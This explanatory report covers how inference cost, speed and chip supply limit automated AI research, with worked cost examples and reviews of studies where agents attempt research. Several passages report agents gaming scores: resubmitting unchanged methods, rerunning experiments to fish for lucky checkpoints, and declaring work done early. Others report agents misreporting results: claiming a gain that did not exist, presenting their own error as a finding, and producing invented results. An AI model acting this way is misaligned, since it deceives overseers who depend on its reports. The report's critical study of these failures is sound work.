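# Inference cost and speed as a limit on automated AI research

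## What an AI researcher consumes when it runs

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of improving AI systems: they propose ideas, write code to test them, run the tests and interpret the results. The systems that do this today are language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to take in text and produce more of it, including code. Once a laboratory has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for, each working on its own thread of research, which it can't do with a human researcher. But each copy occupies expensive chips for as long as it works, and those chips limit how fast it can work.

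An AI that matches human researchers will speed up research less than its ability alone would suggest if it is very expensive to run or works only at human pace. Imagine a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and an AI that does their job exactly as well as they do. If each copy costs $1,000 an hour to run, 1,000 copies working around the clock would cost $8.76 billion a year. A copy works 8,760 hours a year, compared with perhaps 2,000 for a person, so this is equivalent to hiring about 4,400 extra staff at $2 million each. The laboratory might do as well to hire people. If copies instead cost almost nothing but work at human pace, the laboratory can run 100,000 of them, and any work that splits into independent pieces will go much faster. But a line of research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last will still take about as many working hours as before, although the copies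 do not stop at night.

The question matters because of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far exceeding them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to produce so much progress in one year that AI will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical. Fast scenarios usually rest on the feedback loop described in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which AI designs better software, which makes AI more capable, so it can design still better software. If that loop can continue without more chips or human staff, the result is a software intelligence explosion. It would be faster and harder to govern than an explosion that needs new chips and factories, according to Forethought's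 *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

Running costs partly determine which of these happens. A laboratory whose AI researchers are expensive to run can run more of them by buying chips or by finding software that makes each copy cheaper. If software stops reducing that cost, takeoff can go no faster than the industry builds chips and data centres.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

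A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Software converts the text into a sequence of integers, each representing an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces more integers, which software converts back into text. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training one, and it has two stages.

During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called the key and the value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The chips keep these keys and values in memory as the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the chips cannot produce the parts of a long answer in parallel.

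Different parts of the hardware limit prefill and decode. In prefill, the chips fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers fixed by training) and apply them to thousands of tokens together, so the speed of arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. In decode, the chips fetch all the weights and re-read the entire KV cache for each new token, but do comparatively little arithmetic. Decode therefore spends most of its time moving data, and its speed depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, than on the chip's advertised calculations per second.

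The cache can be very large. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

where the first 2 stands for keys and values and the last for the two bytes that store each number. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the weights take up 16 GB. The cache takes up about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000, more than the model itself. An AI researcher that keeps a long record of its work in view pays for that record with every token it writes.

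### Why many users share one set of chips

Fetching all the weights to produce one token is wasteful, and the remedy is batching: the chips fetch the weights once and use them to write the next token for many users together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from the simplest case, a single chip and prompts short enough for the cache to be negligible. With N parameters of p bytes each, memory bandwidth W, C calculations per second and b users, the wait for each token is

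time per token = the larger of pN/W and 2Nb/C

The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. Since the first does not depend on b, adding users does not slow generation until the two terms are equal, at b = pC/2W. Up to that point, each extra user lowers the cost per token. Beyond it, adding users slows generation for everyone and saves no more money.

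*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, has a fuller calculation that adds prefill and the reading of the cache. It considers a rack of 72 Nvidia chips serving Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, to users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. With b users, a round of answers takes 869 + 0.5b milliseconds up to about 870 users and 1.5b milliseconds beyond that. The table below is calculated from these two formulas, and its last column assumes a hypothetical rent of $216 an hour for the rack, or $3 per chip.

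| Users sharing the rack | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 | $52 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 | $0.55 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 | $0.09 |
| 1,740 | 380 | 667,000 | $0.09 |

The cost per token of running the same model on the same chips varies by a factor of almost 600, depending on how many users share them.

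Real systems fall short of these figures, and speed is considerably more expensive on them than the table suggests. When Epoch AI fitted its model to benchmark runs, it found that memory delivered about 30% of its rated bandwidth and that each token incurred a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, which batching does not remove. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) shows one configuration in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. The paper compares this to choosing between a race car and a bus, which spreads its cost over many passengers but makes them wait at one another's stops.

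### The agent loop

To be useful as a researcher, a model generally has to work as an agent, which means it is connected to tools, such as a command line on which it can run programs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model gives a final answer.

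A coding agent's prompt keeps growing as it works. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, cite an average of 20 to 30 exchanges per task and note that an agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and in some cases passes a million. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. When a session approaches this limit, OpenAI's agent replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

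Reusing the KV cache keeps this affordable. In a 30-step task that opens with a 10,000-token prompt, the model might write 1,000 tokens and the tool return 3,000 at each step. If the chips reprocessed the full context at every step, they would read about 2 million tokens over the task. With the cache, they would process only the new input, about 97,000 tokens. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls processing only the new input "append prefill".

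A single long addition, such as a large file the agent opens, can still fully occupy a chip, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* points out. In recorded sessions of commercial coding agents, Shan and colleagues found a median input of 140,000 tokens, of which the cache could in theory supply about 99%. Reusing the cache reduces only the prefill work, and decode still has to read the long cache for each new token.

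### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Price per token is what a user pays for a unit of text, usually quoted per million tokens. Tokens per task is the amount of text a model gets through before the job is done, including its reasoning and its failed attempts. Serial speed is the rate at which one copy writes, in tokens per second. Throughput is the total rate at which a set of chips writes for all its copies together. Some simple arithmetic connects them:

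- cost of a task = tokens per task × price per token
- time for a task = tokens written ÷ serial speed, plus time spent waiting for tools
- copies running at once = throughput ÷ serial speed

(In practice, providers charge different prices for tokens read and tokens written, so the first line is a sum over the two.)

A task can be expensive even when the price per token is low. If a new model costs half as much per token but writes three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. This is a realistic concern because one way to make models more capable is to train them to make good use of longer answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that much of the gain from reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, comes from this use of longer answers. Similarly, high throughput doesn't mean that each copy runs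 fast. In the table above, going from 870 users to 1,740 doesn't change throughput but halves the speed of each copy.

Price also differs from the cost of serving, which is what the provider spends on chips to produce the tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so for them this cost is largely rent. Epoch AI infers from press reports of Anthropic's accounts that the company spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 to earn $4.5 billion, or 60 cents per dollar of revenue. That is an average over the whole business, and the markup on any one model may be quite different. Erdil estimated that companies serving Meta's open models charged less than twice what they paid to rent the chips.

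A laboratory that uses its own model for research pays what it costs to run the model, not the public price, so public prices probably overstate its bill. But when chips are scarce, the laboratory also gives up the income it could have earned by using those chips to serve paying customers.

### What else a laboratory does with its chips

Training uses chips to produce the model that the laboratory will release. Before that, researchers run experiments, training and testing models, often small ones, to find out which ideas work. Inference runs finished models, for customers or for the laboratory's own AI researchers. Training and experiments need separate names because final training can be a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, show that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and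 development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of released models. The categories overlap somewhat, since part of the remainder paid for generating artificial training data, which is itself inference.

An AI researcher draws on two of these pools. Suppose a copy spends ten minutes writing a training script, then waits six hours while 64 chips run it. The copy uses very little inference, but its experiment uses 384 chip-hours. Much writing on AI progress calls both "compute" without saying which kind it means. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explicitly uses the word only for the inference that runs automated researchers, and its model leaves out any shortage of chips for training or experiments.

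Laboratories own and rent many kinds of chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) takes the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second, divides it by the figure for the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these calculations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit measures arithmetic speed and decode depends mostly on memory, two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may generate tokens at rather different rates.

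### What could hold the research back

If the invented laboratory put its AI to work and progress barely changed, there could be several reasons. The AI might be unable to do some research tasks, however many copies the laboratory runs. It might be able to do the work, but inference cost might make it too expensive to run in large numbers. Serial speed might be too low, and spending more would help only up to a point because the hardware limits how fast one copy can write. Or the laboratory might have too little experiment compute to test good ideas as fast as the copies produce them, since experiments and copies compete for the same chips.

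Takeoff depends heavily on which of these limits binds, because they would ease at different rates and for different reasons. Better software can let the same chips run more copies, but it may do much less to shorten a queue of experiments that each need thousands of chips for a week. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output that a unit of inference compute yields on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like adding more AI researchers, but the tasks they cannot do still limit overall progress. Greater capability on a fixed stock of chips spreads the same workforce over more tasks.

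The first step in estimating what AI researchers would add is to determine whether a bigger budget can make up for missing ability. The next steps are to estimate what an hour of AI research work costs, how fast that cost will fall, how fast one copy can work, and how many copies a laboratory's chips can run. The estimate then has to account for whether the chips run more copies or faster ones, and how they are split between AI researchers and their experiments. The resulting figure for research progress can be used to check the assumptions in takeoff forecasts. Comparing how fast efficiency and ability are growing indicates which is likely to be the next limit.

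## Checking whether a bigger budget makes up for missing ability

Running 100,000 copies of a model adds little to research if none of them can do the work. Researchers can test whether a bigger budget helps by holding the model fixed, raising its budget and measuring how often it succeeds. The budget may be tokens for one long attempt, many separate attempts at the same task, or chips for experiments. If the success rate keeps rising with the budget, cost is the limit and cheaper inference will ease it, but if the rate levels off, the laboratory needs a better model.

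In a job test that Anthropic wrote for performance engineers, candidates speed up a program, and the score is the number of processor cycles it takes, so lower is better. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* reproduces the company's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has since superseded. The model reached 1,790 cycles in a casual session, 1,579 after two hours in software that kept it working, and 1,487 after 11.5 hours. The last nine and a half hours saved only 92 cycles, but the same model got down to 1,363 when Anthropic improved the software around it.

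On this task, a large budget made up for some gaps between models but not others. Claude Opus 4 got down to only 2,164 cycles after many hours, far worse than Opus 4.5 did in a casual session. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given much more than two hours, reached 1,548 cycles and beat the two-hour score of Opus 4.5.

Studies of automated AI research rarely include a curve like this. Most give each model a single budget, so the best clues to whether a bigger budget would have helped are how the agents spent the one they had and where they went wrong.

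### Why repeated attempts need a good check

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct, a hundred attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If a computer can check the answers, the laboratory keeps the one that passes. If nobody can tell good answers from bad, picking one at random still succeeds only 2% of the time. If a reviewer accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones, only about 17% of the accepted answers will be correct, however many attempts the laboratory pays for.

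The formula also assumes that p is the same for every task. If a model has a 5% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average success rate rises from 2.5% with one attempt to nearly 50% with a hundred, then levels off. Extrapolating from the first twenty attempts would therefore greatly overestimate the gain from a thousand more.

Noisy scores are a further problem in most research. If 150 methods are all equally useless and their scores vary at random, the best score will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A longer search finds a higher score by luck, which is easy to mistake for progress. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) examined seven procedures by which agents improve their own prompts, skills and memories, using six models and more than 10 million model calls. Some of the proposed changes helped, but selecting them by score was no better than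 choosing at random, so errors built up from round to round. Generating more proposals would not have fixed this, though more precise scoring might have.

### Work that a computer can check

Large software projects show how much a budget can achieve when results are easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in early 2026 at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two projects that would each take people 3 to 30 person-years. After an hour or two of human guidance, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. The agents wrote a set of tests and then kept improving the program against it. Bad decisions made tests fail, and the agents could fix them in a later round, so mistakes rarely ruined a project.

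More inference would plausibly have taken these projects further, since they still had bugs and missing features, and the agents tended to declare the work finished too early. But the time estimates are one researcher's own, the post does not name the projects, and no human team did the same work for comparison. The agents also wrote low-quality code, which the tests did not catch.

The same set-up did much less well on an AI research task that was also easy to check, improving something already well optimised. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Changing the prompts and the surrounding software made surprisingly little difference. A larger budget would probably have paid for more small adjustments.

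*An apple picking model for AI R&D* contains a similar contrast between AI and human contributions. An AI method made a small program used in AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible, one of the deeper contributions was Muon, a new training algorithm that came from people's original research and cut training time by 21%. A computer can score both tasks, so easy checking alone is not enough when progress depends on a new idea.

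*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that a budget can replace some human research. It covers ten kinds of unwanted model behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score from a separate evaluator and tried again. The agents could see one another's methods and scores.

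Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method got zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising their own methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

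The budget clearly mattered in this case, since scores rose over successive attempts and a run of an hour or two would often have lost. Chen and colleagues estimate that inference cost about $4 an hour for each agent, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. At that rate, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130 in inference, not counting the chips that trained the models.

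However, the comparison favors the agents. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it, as the paper acknowledges. Luck can't explain all of the result, because the leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Chen and colleagues found cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score, in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored.

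People had also done an important part of the research before the agents began, by choosing what to measure. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. The experiment therefore shows what agents can do once someone has built a good set of benchmarks, but not whether they could build one.

### Inventing a method and answering an open question

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. Each model received 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and had no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. That technique came from a recent human paper that neither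 model had seen.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it also slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model reported a gain. The experiments cost thousands of dollars.

More experiments probably would not have helped. When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). With ten times as many GPU-hours and the same habits, the agents might have reported higher scores for methods that were no better.

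The agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training, and both showed signs of remembering it. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result. Fable 5 also fell short of it when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

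The test covered only one technique, and each model had only one budget, so it cannot rule out success at 30,000 GPU-hours. The agents also had a fixed amount of compute for experiments, and the test did not separately vary how many tokens they used to think about the results. Reasoning more carefully about the same experiments might have helped more than running additional ones.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to varying the budget, partly by accident. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model for tables. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of inference, rented GPUs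 and web access. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and did not return to them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their inference budget unspent, although they could see how much remained and had instructions encouraging them to use it.

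Each agent could also send its draft to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, using software that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. This agent spent its full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It failed in many of the same ways as the agents in the first runs. The model and the software changed along with the spending, so this run doesn't isolate the effect of budget. Still, it suggests that the unspent money in the first runs was more a symptom of poor judgement than the cause of failure.

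Using extra inference for reasoning did help. In trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off, the literature reviews were poor and the writing was much worse. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively conclude that more reasoning within each model call might improve the results, but that more days or a bigger budget would not change them much.

Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own views on how to answer the questions, and their original projects had used far more GPU-hours. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. A more interesting uncertainty is whether the AI reviewer would recognise a good paper. It rejected every draft, but every draft was bad. If it could recognise a good one, a laboratory might generate a hundred papers and keep the few that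 passed, which would make a larger budget much more useful.

### Judging which research is worth doing

A choice of research project is harder to check than a piece of software, because the result may take months and nobody sees what the rejected project would have found. Laboratories seem to have left this choice to people. *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas.

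*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this kind of judgement with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence of any ability. The evidence for a gap between the models and the researchers is stronger, but the benchmark measures agreement with human preferences, which don't always predict which project would succeed.

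The models may also have had too small a budget. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong objected that Fable 5 used very few tokens and could not search the web, and that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. It would be easy to repeat the test with a hundred times as many tokens, and until someone does, it is unclear how much of the gap more inference could close.

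Related evidence suggests a bigger budget would bring only a modest improvement. In *rTaste*, agents read a new paper and proposed five inexpensive experiments, once as a single researcher and once as a team. The team presumably used more inference, but on average its experiments were not measurably better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had agents write more than 90,000 proposals from the research literature up to 2025, then compared them with papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into concrete approaches. A collection this large probably includes some excellent proposals, but a laboratory would need good judgement to find them.

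Everyday research work mixes tasks of both kinds. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards applied to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met the employee standard.

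Some of the October failures look fixable with more inference. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a discovery about the models. A second agent checking the work might well have noticed the mistake. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, a supervising agent caught all five of the false or invented results the researchers found in its assistants' work. A cluttered chart is harder to fix this way, because the checking agent needs the taste the first one lacked. Hong and colleagues did not report results at different budgets, and their percentages measure how much of a rubric the models satisfied, not how likely another attempt is to succeed.

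### A rule for sorting research tasks

The cost of checking can be added to the arithmetic of repeated attempts. If an attempt costs c, a reliable check costs v, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one success is

(c + v) / p

The table below applies this to an attempt that uses $20 of inference. The prices of the checks are illustrative.

| How the laboratory checks a result | p = 20% | p = 2% | p = 0.1% |
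|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test, $1 | $105 | $1,050 | $21,000 |
| One hour of an expert's time, $150 | $850 | $8,500 | $170,000 |
| Large training run, $100,000 | $500,100 | $5,001,000 | $100,020,000 |

If inference became free, the cost would fall by 95% in the first row and 12% in the second, and would hardly change in the third. Cheap copies of a model therefore help most with work that is cheap to check, even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. When a check requires a large training run, a laboratory gains more from a model that is right more often.

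To check whether a bigger budget makes up for missing ability on a task, a laboratory can run the same model at its normal budget and at ten and a hundred times that budget. It should then use a test the agents have not seen to score both the best result they produced and the result they chose to submit.

- If the submitted result keeps improving, budget limits the task, and more or cheaper copies will help.
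- If the best result improves but the submitted one does not, the agents can produce good work but cannot recognise it. The laboratory should spend the money on better checks or on human reviewers.
- If neither improves, ability limits the task at any budget the laboratory can afford.

By this rule, more copies would help with only part of AI research. Redwood Research lists several kinds of work that are cheap to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise specification, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a good benchmark. Most machine-learning research at AI companies is not like this, because it requires either expensive experiments or judgement about which ideas to try and what the results mean. An estimate that assumes each copy can do a researcher's whole job will therefore overstate what the copies add.

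The sorting needs repeating for each new model, especially since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the relevant skills. Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from its work tasks because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. For a task like that, only the cost per chart is still in question.

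## Pricing an hour of AI research work

Once a model can do a task, a laboratory needs to know whether it does the task more cheaply than a person. To convert token prices into the price of an hour of research, the laboratory counts the tokens of each kind in an attempt, multiplies each count by its price, adds the cost of failed attempts and human supervision, and divides the total by the hours a researcher would have needed.

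### The four kinds of token on the bill

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that providers charge for four kinds of token when an agent runs. Output tokens cost the most, and new input tokens cost less. If the provider stores the KV cache for new input, it bills those tokens as a cache write, usually at a small premium. It bills each later reuse as a cache read, which is by far the cheapest of the four.

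Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads. On Anthropic's rate card for the earlier 5.1 models, a five-minute cache write costs 1.25 times as much as ordinary input. At the same ratio, a five-minute cache write for Fable 5.2 would cost $10 per million tokens.

Cache reads make up nearly all the tokens in an agent's work. In the coding sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) examined, cache reads accounted for 94.75% of tokens, output for 0.36% and uncached input for 0.017%. The remaining 4.9% must be cache writes. The agents read about 260 cached tokens for every token they wrote. The pattern was similar in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), where agents improve one another's code. Each run used about 186 million tokens, of which 13 million were new.

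### A worked example

*NatureBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can match the best published results from papers in the Nature family of journals. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 24.25 million input tokens and 179,300 output tokens per task. The table below shows what those tokens would cost on Fable 5.2, assuming the input divides into cache reads, cache writes and uncached text in the same proportions as in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*.

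| Kind of token | Millions of tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 23.06 | $0.20 | $4.61 |
| Cache writes | 1.19 | $10.00 | $11.86 |
| Uncached input | 0.004 | $8.00 | $0.03 |
| Output | 0.18 | $40.00 | $7.17 |
| Total | 24.43 | | $23.67 |

The total is close to the $21.65 that *NatureBench* reports for Opus 4.7 at that model's own prices. Without caching, all 24.25 million input tokens would cost $8 per million and the total would be $201, so caching lowers the bill by 88%.

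The size of the cache discount can matter more than the input and output prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the price page for a model from September, lists $10 for input and $50 for output, 25% more than Fable 5.2. But OpenAI charges $1 for cache reads, five times Fable's price, so the same task would cost $47, about twice as much as with Fable. OpenAI also doubles its input and cache rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens. Long sessions often pass that point. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, the average number of cached tokens per step rose from 70,000 in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last.

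Cache expiry also raises the cost of running research agents. Anthropic sells cache writes that last five minutes or an hour. If an agent with 300,000 tokens of history waits six hours for a training run to finish, the provider must process that history again, which costs about $3 instead of 6 cents. If the agent checks on its experiments every few hours, this charge recurs with each check.

### Adding failures and supervision

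As before, repeating an attempt with success rate p until it works costs (c + v) / p on average. Here c pays for tokens and v for a person's time to check the result. If briefing the agent costs b and the task would take a researcher H hours, then

cost per human hour replaced = [(c + v) / p + b] / H

METR (2026) prices a person's time at $150 an hour, or $300,000 a year, which is a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI's November figures on success rates, which show that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

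A three-hour task might use as many tokens as the example above and require 15 minutes of a researcher's time for the briefing and another 15 to check each attempt. The cost would be [($23.67 + $37.50) / 0.46 + $37.50] / 3, or $57 for each hour of the researcher's work replaced, well below the researcher's hourly rate of $150. Tokens account for only $17 of that. The other $40 is for the researcher's time and would remain even if inference were free. Without caching, the total would be $185 per hour replaced, more than the cost of having the researcher do the work.

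An agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so a cautious laboratory would have the researcher take over after one failure. This raises the cost to $114 per hour and cuts the saving to about a quarter. The next table also includes two of OpenAI's other results, using the same costs. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software.

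| Success rate | Repeat until it works | Person takes over after one failure | Repeat, without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | $38 | $64 | $113 |
| 46% | $57 | $114 | $185 |
| 25% | $94 | $145 | $331 |

At a 25% success rate, with a person taking over, the agent saves almost nothing.

In the same example, an agent that makes repeated attempts at a 46% success rate needs roughly 140 million tokens to replace an eight-hour human workday, of which the model writes about 1 million. The weakest number in the calculation is H, because matching a published scientific result probably takes a person far longer than three hours. If the same tokens replaced 30 hours of work, the tokens and cost per hour would both be ten times lower.

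### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most detailed account of a laboratory's own inference use. By mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the rates OpenAI charges outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. An eight-hour day of a junior researcher's time costs $1,200 at $150 an hour, so the median researcher's agents cost more than half as much as a junior researcher, and the agents of the top tenth of users cost at least 5.8 times as much.

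With the worked example's mix of tokens, $600 buys about 310 million tokens on GPT-6 Astra, including 2.3 million output tokens. The $7,000 buys more than 3.6 billion tokens.

Use had grown very quickly. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reads OpenAI's chart as showing median spending near zero in February, about $150 a day in June and $600 by late August. Emberson fits trends to the same kind of data and reports the result in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. By November some researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. Dollar figures can exaggerate growth in the amount of work because they also rise when people switch to a more expensive model. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Token counts avoid this problem, and OpenAI's *How agents are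 transforming work* (2026) reports that the median researcher's output tokens grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

OpenAI also compared agents' running hours with people's working hours. The agents' total was lower until June, but by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this amounts to 24.8 agent-hours per person per day, with many agents running at once.

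If half of researchers use at least $600 a day and a tenth use at least $7,000, the average is at least $940 a day, or $38 per agent-hour. The true average is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that the lower half use nothing and that nobody else uses more than their group's threshold.

The figure for OpenAI's agents measures how long they run, not how much useful research they produce, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out. It therefore doesn't show that the agents do three times as much research as OpenAI's staff. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much running time as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug, and ten agents that try the same idea add ten times as much as one. The figure can also understate the agents' output, because an agent may finish in 20 minutes what takes a person a day.

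OpenAI's data on tasks come closer to measuring output. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI does not report how long these interventions took. An intervention that took 20 minutes of a researcher's time would cost $50, twice the token bill in the worked example. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases, so the rates are approximate.

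Other evidence in the report suggests that agents are doing real work, but only some kinds. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company also had far more chips. They posted fewer requests for help in an internal support channel, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall research progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity. Its definition of "researcher" also includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the median may not describe a typical scientist.

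### List price and actual cost

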